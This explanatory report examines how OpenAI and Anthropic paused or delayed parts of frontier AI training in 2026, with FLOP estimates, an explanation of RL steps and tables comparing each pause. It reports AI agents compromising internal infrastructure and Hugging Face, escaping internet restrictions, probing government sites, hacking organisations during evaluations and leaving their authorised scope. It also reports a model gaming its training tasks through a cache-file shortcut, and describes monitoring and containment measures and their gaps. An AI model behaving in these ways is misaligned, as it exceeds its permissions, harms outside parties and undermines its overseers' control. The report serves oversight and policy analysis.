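# Partial training pauses at frontier AI labs: what they stop, what keeps running and how to judge them

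## What a frontier lab uses its computers for

A partial pause is a halt to named training or research work at an AI company while its other work continues. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both held back some work on frontier models, the most capable models a lab has, whether released or not. Security incidents led to some of OpenAI's pauses, while Anthropic described its own delay as a precaution. Other research and work on customer-facing products continued during OpenAI's summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

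How much a pause slows a lab depends on what its computers were doing before and what they do instead. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 as equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic's to about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error on both. The two companies rent nearly all of this capacity from cloud providers. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing for research and training and half for serving, which means running finished models for customers and users.

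### One model, from pretraining to release

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights, starting with pretraining, which is usually the largest stage. The model takes in text and other data as tokens, which are small pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. According to Caputo (2025), *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, leading models at the time seemed to use about 15 trillion tokens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that pretraining can take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips (The Decoder, *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*). During a run, the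 lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state from which the run can restart. A lab that interrupts a run therefore loses time but keeps nearly all of the training already done.

Everything after that is post-training. Part of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

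The balance between pretraining and RL has shifted a long way towards RL in a short time. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. Early in 2025, Caputo was already describing a turn by the large companies from ever-bigger pretraining towards reasoning. By August 2026, RL was the stage that OpenAI chose to halt, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the company's "largest planned frontier RL run" among the work still on hold. It is therefore misleading to read these announcements as if the frontier run meant pretraining and the later stages were minor. A pause that covers only one of the two stages leaves the other free to continue.

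Labs evaluate a model both during and after training. Staff and outside testers give it tasks to measure its skill and to check for dangerous abilities or bad conduct. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations of Astra, then unreleased, led OpenAI to say in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Evaluation runs the model without changing its weights, though a lab may train the model further because of what testers find. Release is a decision about who may use the model and also leaves the weights unchanged. A lab's own staff can use the model well before its release.

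### The work that runs beside it

The final training run, which produces the named model, accounts for a small part of a lab's spending on research and development (R&D) computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of such runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. All three estimates have wide error bars, and the OpenAI figure relies on press reports of investor documents and dates from a time when RL was smaller. The estimates also measure dollars rather than operations, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit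 idle between experiments and when jobs fail. Even if every estimate were doubled, though, most R&D compute spending would still fall outside the final run.

Much of that remainder goes to experiments. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. They run trials at various sizes before committing to the expensive run, and some of the models they train are never released. If a lab pauses only the core run, these experiments continue, and the delayed run may include more good ideas than it would have on the original date.

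Labs also generate data by having trained models write text, problems or solutions that later models train on. This is inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, but it is also an early step in a later training run. A lab that pauses only training can therefore continue more of the training effort than it appears to.

Labs also run their models for their own work, and this use grew fast in 2026. The most striking example is coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code over many steps with limited supervision. Until June 2026, the total running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation was below the total of human labour. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the user at the 90th percentile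 more than $7,000. These figures measure use, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up at the same rate. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it, too, delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. This matters for judging a pause because a lab can stop training its next model while the current one keeps writing code for it.

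Supervising this work also takes computing power. OpenAI runs automated classifiers over its models' activity during training and testing, and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

The most visible use is serving models to users, of whom OpenAI has around a billion. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on computing for R&D. Released models also need bug fixes, safety updates and new features, some of which require further training. Epoch AI assumed that later versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o took anywhere from 1% to 100% of the original model's training compute, a wide range that mostly reflects how little outsiders know. Labs also make smaller and cheaper models, for instance by distillation,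 which means training one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another.

Chips can move between many of these jobs. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, researchers found other uses for the freed computing power.

### Counting the work: 2N and 6N

Two approximations put these workloads on one scale. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. To process a token, a model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so inference costs about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters active for each token. (Many large models send a token through only some of their parameters, so N can be far below the total.) Training makes the same forward calculation and then works backwards to find how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward one, which adds 4N and brings training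 to about 6N. For D tokens of training and T tokens of inference:

- training ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference ≈ 2 × N × T

In RL, the model generates attempts at 2N operations per token, then trains on them at 6N. These formulas leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and can matter for agents on long tasks.

Training a small model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Denain and Wu give the Nvidia H800 chip a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of it. At 25%, a chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the run needs about 67,000 chip-hours. That is just under three days on 1,000 chips, or about $135,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Training GPT-4o took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch AI's assumptions, or about 170 to 830 times as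 much.

A 1,000-token exchange with the small model, counting both question and answer, takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, one three-billionth of the compute used to train it. Serving T tokens takes 2NT FLOP and training takes 6ND, so serving catches up with training at T = 3D, whatever the size of the model. For this model that is 3 trillion tokens, or 3 billion exchanges, which a service with a billion users reaches in three days if each user asks one question a day. With 15 trillion training tokens it would take 45 days. Measured in chip-hours, serving catches up even sooner, because inference uses chips less efficiently than training does. A lab that stops training but keeps serving may therefore still have a very busy data centre.

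### Four things the press calls a pause

In the simplest case, a lab halts a training run that is under way. The weights stop changing, and the run can resume later from a checkpoint. OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It stopped training its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

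A lab can also postpone a run that has not begun. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used "paused" in its headline, but in the announcement it quoted, Amodei wrote of a delay. When a start is postponed, no half-trained model is left waiting for chips, preparations can continue, and outsiders have little beyond the lab's word for when the run would otherwise have begun. OpenAI's posts do not make clear whether any training in its large RL run had taken place before the hold. Its post of 18 August called the run "planned", but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, said the company "restarted" it on 28 August.

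A release hold keeps a model from customers but need not affect its training or its use inside the lab. In November, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models but had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. Labs often combine holds with other measures. Axios reported both slower development and a likely later release for Astra.

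"Pause" can also mean a stop to all development, including experiments and internal research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them halted some training runs, postponed others and held back releases, but neither stopped all development. Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Because the word "pause" reveals little about what stops, it is more useful to ask of each workload whether a pause limited to frontier training would affect it and whether it makes the strongest model stronger. The answers below are for the usual case, and the wording of a particular announcement can change them.

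| Workload | Would a pause limited to frontier training touch it? | Does it make the strongest model stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next frontier model | Yes, unless the pause covers only RL | Yes, directly |
| Post-training a frontier model, including RL | Yes, unless the pause covers only pretraining | Yes, directly |
| Evaluating frontier models | Usually not | Not by itself, though results guide later training |
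| Small experiments | Usually not | Later, when the winning ideas enter a frontier run |
| Generating training data | Usually not | Later, when a frontier run trains on the data |
| Internal inference by coding agents | No, unless the lab also restricts use of the model | Indirectly, by speeding up research |
| Monitoring | No, and it may grow | No |
| Serving customers and users | No | Not directly, though it helps pay for the chips |
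| Updating released models | Only if the released model is also a frontier model and the update needs training | Only if the update improves the strongest model |
| Distilling smaller models | Usually not | No, it brings a weaker model closer to the strongest |

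## What the pauses of 2026 stopped and what kept running

Most of what matters in a pause announcement is what stopped, what was exempt, how long the stop lasted, what ended it, and what the lab released in the meantime. Readers often have to gather these details from several places. For instance, OpenAI described the scope of its summer pause in a post on research security, but gave the restart date of its largest training run in a later post about a forthcoming model.

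By August, the frontier companies had settled on the "more anodyne" term "pacing", and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). "Pacing" is a poor guide to what a company has restricted because it doesn't specify a workload or a date. The qualifiers around the term are more useful because they specify the kind of training, the models and the purpose. Work that an announcement doesn't mention has probably continued, but the omission is weak evidence, since companies describe their restrictions and rarely list everything that went on as usual.

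### OpenAI, July to August

OpenAI's summer restrictions followed a security incident in which its AI agents compromised its own research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering this, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (A container is a closed-off software environment, meant to keep the code that runs inside it apart from everything else.)

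The halt covered some inference as well as training. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that immediately after the incident it had paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. By that wording, a frontier model that only produced text could keep running in the same clusters. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed further changes first, so the halt has no single end date.

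The part that made the headlines was narrower. OpenAI stopped RL on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks. That description excludes pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, as well as any training of older models or models meant only for research. On 1 September, OpenAI described the same pause more loosely as "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", which names a model but does not widen the scope.

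OpenAI gave no dates for the two-week pause, saying only that it came after the incident. If it began on 20 July, it ended on about 3 August, four days before the company made its concerns about Astra public. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had apparently ended before outsiders could read about it.

OpenAI separately held back its largest planned frontier RL run until 28 August. The start date of this hold is also uncertain. It lasted at least ten days, counting from the post of 18 August, and at most 39 days if OpenAI imposed it no earlier than 20 July. OpenAI said in September that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the version that customers received that month did not have to wait for them.

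OpenAI placed Astra itself under tighter rules from 7 August, when it decided that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards for each, a model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and would pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

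Astra training and evaluations that met the new standard could run, and the rest waited until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. A significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still waiting on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the move, OpenAI prioritized safety work and alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

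Outside these limits, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to gather the evidence it wanted before starting the large run. It also continued its product work, and later wrote that the summer pause "did not halt all research". The size of a run did not reliably show whether it was going ahead. On 18 August smaller runs were under way while the largest waited, but by 1 September the largest was running again and OpenAI was still holding back "some smaller experimental training runs".

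OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them. It required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, and it added controls to keep higher-risk workloads off the internet. It also red-teamed its own research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that meeting these standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either.

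The other condition was wider monitoring. OpenAI's automated monitors had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered all the other training and inference that used tools. The company then required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools. The summer pause also led to a standing rule for pausing individual runs. If an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

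It is unclear how far the Hugging Face incident caused these measures, even though they followed it. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, however, OpenAI wrote that after the incident it had put its commitment to slow down when necessary "into action" by pausing RL.

The role of the Preparedness Framework is also unclear. Fortune reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the critical threshold, and that the company had determined that Astra posed a critical risk. But in its 18 August post, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, at the end of the slowdown and four days after restarting the large run. At the same time, it announced that it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for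 release.

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), 27 days after it said it would slow the model's development. A limited set of organisations got access first, and OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but its post of 1 September doesn't give the original release date, so the post doesn't show how long the delay was.

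Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. That can be true only of training, because OpenAI had already paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks and later restored it in limited form, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

### Anthropic, July to August

Axios reported on 19 August that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Twelve days later, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

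External cyber evaluations test a model's hacking ability and involve outside partners. An RL environment is the setting where a model attempts its training tasks, such as a simulated computer with files, tools and a program that scores the result. Both measures date from the weeks around 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

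Anthropic's two statements are compatible because the two companies paused different things. OpenAI stopped all RL on a class of models, while Anthropic stopped RL only in some environments and could still train the same models in others. As Anthropic described it, the restriction did not cover pretraining, lower-risk RL or serving customers. How much training remained depends on what share of it the risky environments had provided, which the term "higher-risk" does not specify.

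The timing matters when comparing the two labs. Someone following the news in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI had paused some training and that Anthropic had seen no need to. By the end of the month, both companies had reported pausing some RL.

### OpenAI, September

OpenAI's second pause was shorter and more broadly worded. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

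Press accounts differ on what triggered the pause. OpenAI's own incident report links it to the event of 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company reasoned that its argument that the training was safe had assumed a model without access to the live internet, and that this assumption had failed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. That timing makes these separate incidents look like the cause.

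The accounts also differ on the date of the incident. Singh's Reuters report of 23 October, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, put it on 2 September. OpenAI published its own account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the same day. The Reuters date is almost certainly a slip for 20 September, the date in OpenAI's incident report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as resuming on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also gives 20 September. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days. A later version of the Reuters report, in The Straits Times, has only "in September".

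The eleven days are counted from when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The company wrote that it had "subsequently decided" on the wider pause, and according to AsiaOne's chronology it did so on or just after 25 September. For most of the work involved, the halt may therefore have lasted closer to six days than eleven.

It is less clear whether the pause stopped any pretraining. In OpenAI's sentence, "with tool-use" may describe only inference, in which case all training of the most capable models stopped, including pretraining. It may instead describe the whole list, in which case the pause covered RL and other work in which a model acts through tools, and pretraining, which involves no tools, could have continued. Business Standard took the sentence to mean all training. OpenAI's statement about the restart suggests the narrower reading, because it mentions only "reinforcement learning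 (RL) training and internal inference" as having resumed, but neither account settles the question.

According to the statement about the restart, the tool-using inference that resumed on 1 October was internal. The halt to such inference by the most capable models therefore did not cover customers' use of Astra, which had been available to them for 17 days when the incident happened. This fits with OpenAI's products having stayed online throughout. The pause also did not cover work on models below the top tier.

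Some tool-using inference inside OpenAI almost certainly continued, because much of the safety work needed for the restart consisted of running the kind of model that the pause was about. OpenAI had promised to stay paused until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system". It used AI agents for the red-teaming and wrote that it had used its strongest models to test the boundaries of its training environment. The effort took a vast amount of computing power, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

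The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave the training systems some outside connection. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors. It also reported finding no way onto the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors. That is a modest standard, because it doesn't rule out routes that take effort to exploit or routes that the monitors would notice.

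When training resumed, OpenAI kept a restriction that came out of the pause: its frontier models now train without access to the live internet and practise on a stored copy of web material instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company plans to continue this way until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI did not explain what those improvements would look like, so there is no published test for lifting the restriction.

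OpenAI wrote that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly. It abandoned the run rather than restarting it from a checkpoint, regardless of what it had already spent.

The incident also tested the summer's safeguards, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its large RL run. The company expected the affected run to stop automatically, but it did not, and there was confusion over whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reported. In August OpenAI had allowed 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm. When a lab ends a pause because new safeguards are in place, their first real use can be better evidence than the announcement. In this case they failed in part, because the monitoring raised an alert but staff stopped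 the run late.

OpenAI published its account of the restart 22 days after training resumed. Until then, an outsider relying only on the September statement would have believed the pause was still in force. OpenAI's two headline pauses took up at most 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, or about a third. They did not cover the same work, so that fraction overstates how long any one activity was paused.

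### Releases held back

At the same time, OpenAI was holding back a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned a public release for October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised scope and called it "our most aligned model to date". A later version that has been trained further needs its own safety evidence, even if the earlier one tested well.

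The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra overlapped with the training pause for a few days, but the two were separate decisions. The model remained unreleased when training restarted on 1 October. Meta's delay of its Muse model was also a release hold. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

### Anthropic, November

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The run moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If Anthropic had planned to start before 20 November, the delay is longer than that, because six weeks would end in December.

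Anthropic postponed only the start of pretraining, to January. Smaller research continued, and several of the safety measures that Mathur lists also help prepare for the postponed run. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and strengthening its RL environments to make models better aligned. It is also assessing significant algorithmic advances for safety, and for how well people can monitor the resulting models, before using those advances in training. Advances that pass this assessment can go into the postponed run.

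Anthropic is also reassigning staff. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Moving that many people could slow the everyday research that the delay doesn't affect, particularly if they would have designed the next experiments. Neither of OpenAI's pause announcements included a comparable staff figure.

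Anthropic has already done some of the security work. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive frontier models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write, so the company's current models contribute to the work that has to be finished before the next one starts training.

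Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's condition in September was more specific, since it named a gap to close and a kind of test to run. But Anthropic gave the public a target month, which OpenAI had not done when it announced its pause.

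Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following" a framework that he wants legislators to adopt. The framework would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. No regulator had that role in the November delay, and Anthropic could shorten or lengthen it as it chose.

Along with the delay, Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold, Scripps News reported, while it continued to serve its existing models. A hold on general release may still allow release to selected customers. In August, Axios had described both OpenAI and Anthropic as releasing models first to select partners, so a new model could be in commercial use during such a hold.

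The other measure is a voluntary rule at Anthropic that a new frontier model must wait 14 days before it may help build its successors, with an exemption for safety work. The rule is a step toward one of the five principles in Amodei's essay, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI models develop more capable AI models with ever less human involvement.

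The rule restricts internal inference by one model for one purpose and doesn't stop any training. The previous model can keep writing code for the next one. Anthropic gives up the new model's advantage over the old one for those two weeks, which may be small after a minor update and large after a major advance. The year's other restrictions were single events, but this one applies again with each new frontier model.

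How much the 14 days restrict developers therefore depends on how narrowly the exemption defines safety work. A new model could start at once on evaluations, monitoring or security, and some of that work is hard to separate from building a successor. Better RL environments, for example, make training both safer and more productive. Under a broad definition, developers could still get most of the benefit of using the model during the 14 days.

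### The cases side by side

The table lists restrictions of different lengths separately, even if a company announced them together. In every case the lab decided when to stop, and no outside body had to approve the restart. Existing products stayed online throughout, so the last column lists only new releases and holds on them.

| Case | What stopped | What was exempt | How long | What ended it | What shipped meanwhile |
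|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal access to one model built for long-running tasks | Other models | Unclear | New evaluations and alignment work; access returned in limited form | No release tied to it |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Frontier inference in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Text-only inference | Different for each workload | A check of each workload under new controls | GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September |
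| OpenAI, summer RL pause | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Other research and product work | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | The largest planned frontier RL run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August; between 10 and 39 days if the hold began no earlier than 20 July | New safety and security requirements | GPT-6 Astra, six days after the restart |
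| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra and cyber-related work below the new security standard | Work that met the standard | Many workloads still paused on 18 August | Moving each workload to more secure systems, safety work first | GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limits on cyber use |
| Anthropic, July to August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Pretraining and lower-risk RL | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision | No release tied to it |
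| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models; pretraining uncertain | Less capable models and, in practice, red-teaming | 11 days from the first stopped run; perhaps 6 for the wider pause | Repairs and red-teaming; training resumed on 1 October without live internet access | GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Training and internal use, apart from the September pause | Open-ended when announced | No end reported in September | The original GPT-6 Astra stayed available |
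| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Training and internal use | Unclear | Meta's own decision | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | Start of the next frontier pretraining run | Smaller research and safety work | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress | General release of new frontier models on hold |
| Anthropic, release hold | General release of new frontier models | Existing models | Open-ended when announced | Anthropic's own decision | Existing models only |
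| Anthropic, waiting rule | Use of a new frontier model to help build its successors | Safety work and earlier models | 14 days for each new frontier model | The end of the 14 days | Not applicable |

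## What halts when reinforcement learning is paused

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped RL more often than any other stage of training in 2026. An RL run repeats one short cycle thousands of times, and the machines spend much of each cycle on inference. Pausing RL therefore frees a lot of hardware that can do other work the same day.

### One step of the cycle

Each step starts with a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or software bugs. The model attempts every task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. On a maths problem, a rollout consists of reasoning followed by an answer. On a programming task, the model also runs commands and reads the results, and a single rollout can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

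The lab's software then scores the rollouts. It may run tests on the code, check an answer against a known one, or have another model grade the work. A common method compares each score with the other attempts at the same task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the formula for the result, which researchers call the advantage:

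- advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, although the rollouts take just as much compute to generate.

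Labs vary the formula. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation because, when every rollout in a group solves the task, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn trivial differences in behaviour into large advantages.

After the training program updates the weights, it sends them to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step begins with a slightly different model. A pause in RL stops these updates. More rollouts would then be of little use to that run, so generation normally stops too.

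### Where the machine time goes

A stretch of RL with 20 billion rollout tokens takes about 60 steps at 1,000 tasks per step, 16 rollouts per task and 20,000 tokens per rollout. For a model with N = 100 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes 2N FLOP per token, or 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Updating the weights takes 6N FLOP per token, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so generation is only a quarter of the combined arithmetic.

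Generation takes a much larger share of the time than of the computation, because chips generate text inefficiently. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to keep loading the weights and the stored context from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this loading as the main limit on speed. Updating is more efficient because it can process the tokens of a finished rollout together. Suppose generation runs at 10% of the chips' peak speed and updating at 40%. On the H800 chips from the earlier example, generation then takes about 11,200 chip-hours and updating about 8,400, so generation accounts for 57% of the machine time.

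The percentage depends heavily on those two assumptions. Generation takes more than half the time whenever its efficiency is less than a third of the update's. If updating reached only 25% of peak speed, generation's share of the time would fall to about 45%. The example probably overstates RL's overall efficiency, because it implies that the chips average 23% of their peak, whereas Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for RL in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

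Most measurements put generation's share of the time for a step higher than the example does. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the share was roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own tests it was 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) reports 66% to 73% on maths and 56% on office tasks. Some of this time is spent waiting, because in the simplest set-up no update can start until the longest rollout has finished, and machines that finish early sit idle.

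Many labs avoid the wait by generating rollouts and updating the model in parallel on separate machines. *ReFlow* (2026) describes this arrangement. For its Composer 2 model, Cursor generated rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, it uploaded only the changes to the weights, which took up a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters.

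The machines freed by a pause are easy to reuse. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts run on the same inference software that labs use for serving. A lab can therefore switch the machines that generated rollouts to serving customers, running evaluations or running coding agents. The machines that updated the model are suited to pretraining and fine-tuning. If the pause also covers inference with tools, as OpenAI's did, the lab can't use the machines for some of these purposes internally.

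### What stopping a run costs

A lab loses little computation when it pauses reinforcement learning. Cursor saves the weights at every step. It also saves groups of rollouts whose advantages have been computed, and unfinished rollouts with a snapshot of their software environment. After a restart, its system loads what is ready and generates the rest. Even a lab that saved only the weights at every step would lose at most one step, which in the example above takes about 315 chip-hours, or $630 at $2 per chip-hour.

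The saved rollouts stay useful throughout the pause. A rollout goes stale when the model that produced it changes, and the weights don't change during a pause. But if the lab rebuilds its environments in the meantime, as OpenAI did in the summer, the old snapshots may no longer work. The lab loses far more if it abandons the run, as OpenAI did with the run that set off its September pause.

The bigger loss is calendar time. *SortedRL* reports that a round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At 20 minutes per step, a two-week pause lasts as long as about 1,000 steps. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the reasoning model of the same name, describes RL runs lasting thousands of steps, so the pause would equal a noticeable part of a run but not most of it.

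Labs pay for reserved clusters even when the chips are idle. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for Astra's training run, its largest ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. The actual loss is the difference in value between the planned run and whatever the lab does with the chips instead.

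Pausing a run disrupts staff plans because other work depends on it. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in one model. With this approach, pausing only the coding run would also delay the combined model and its final tests. Some people can work ahead, but those who need the finished weights have to wait or change projects.

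### What a lab can do in the meantime

Better tasks and graders probably speed up the work after a restart more than anything else. During RL for Composer 2.5, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to select and create harder ones as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild the feature and pass the program's tests. The model sometimes found shortcuts, and once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Engineers don't need to train the frontier model to find and repair tasks that allow such shortcuts.

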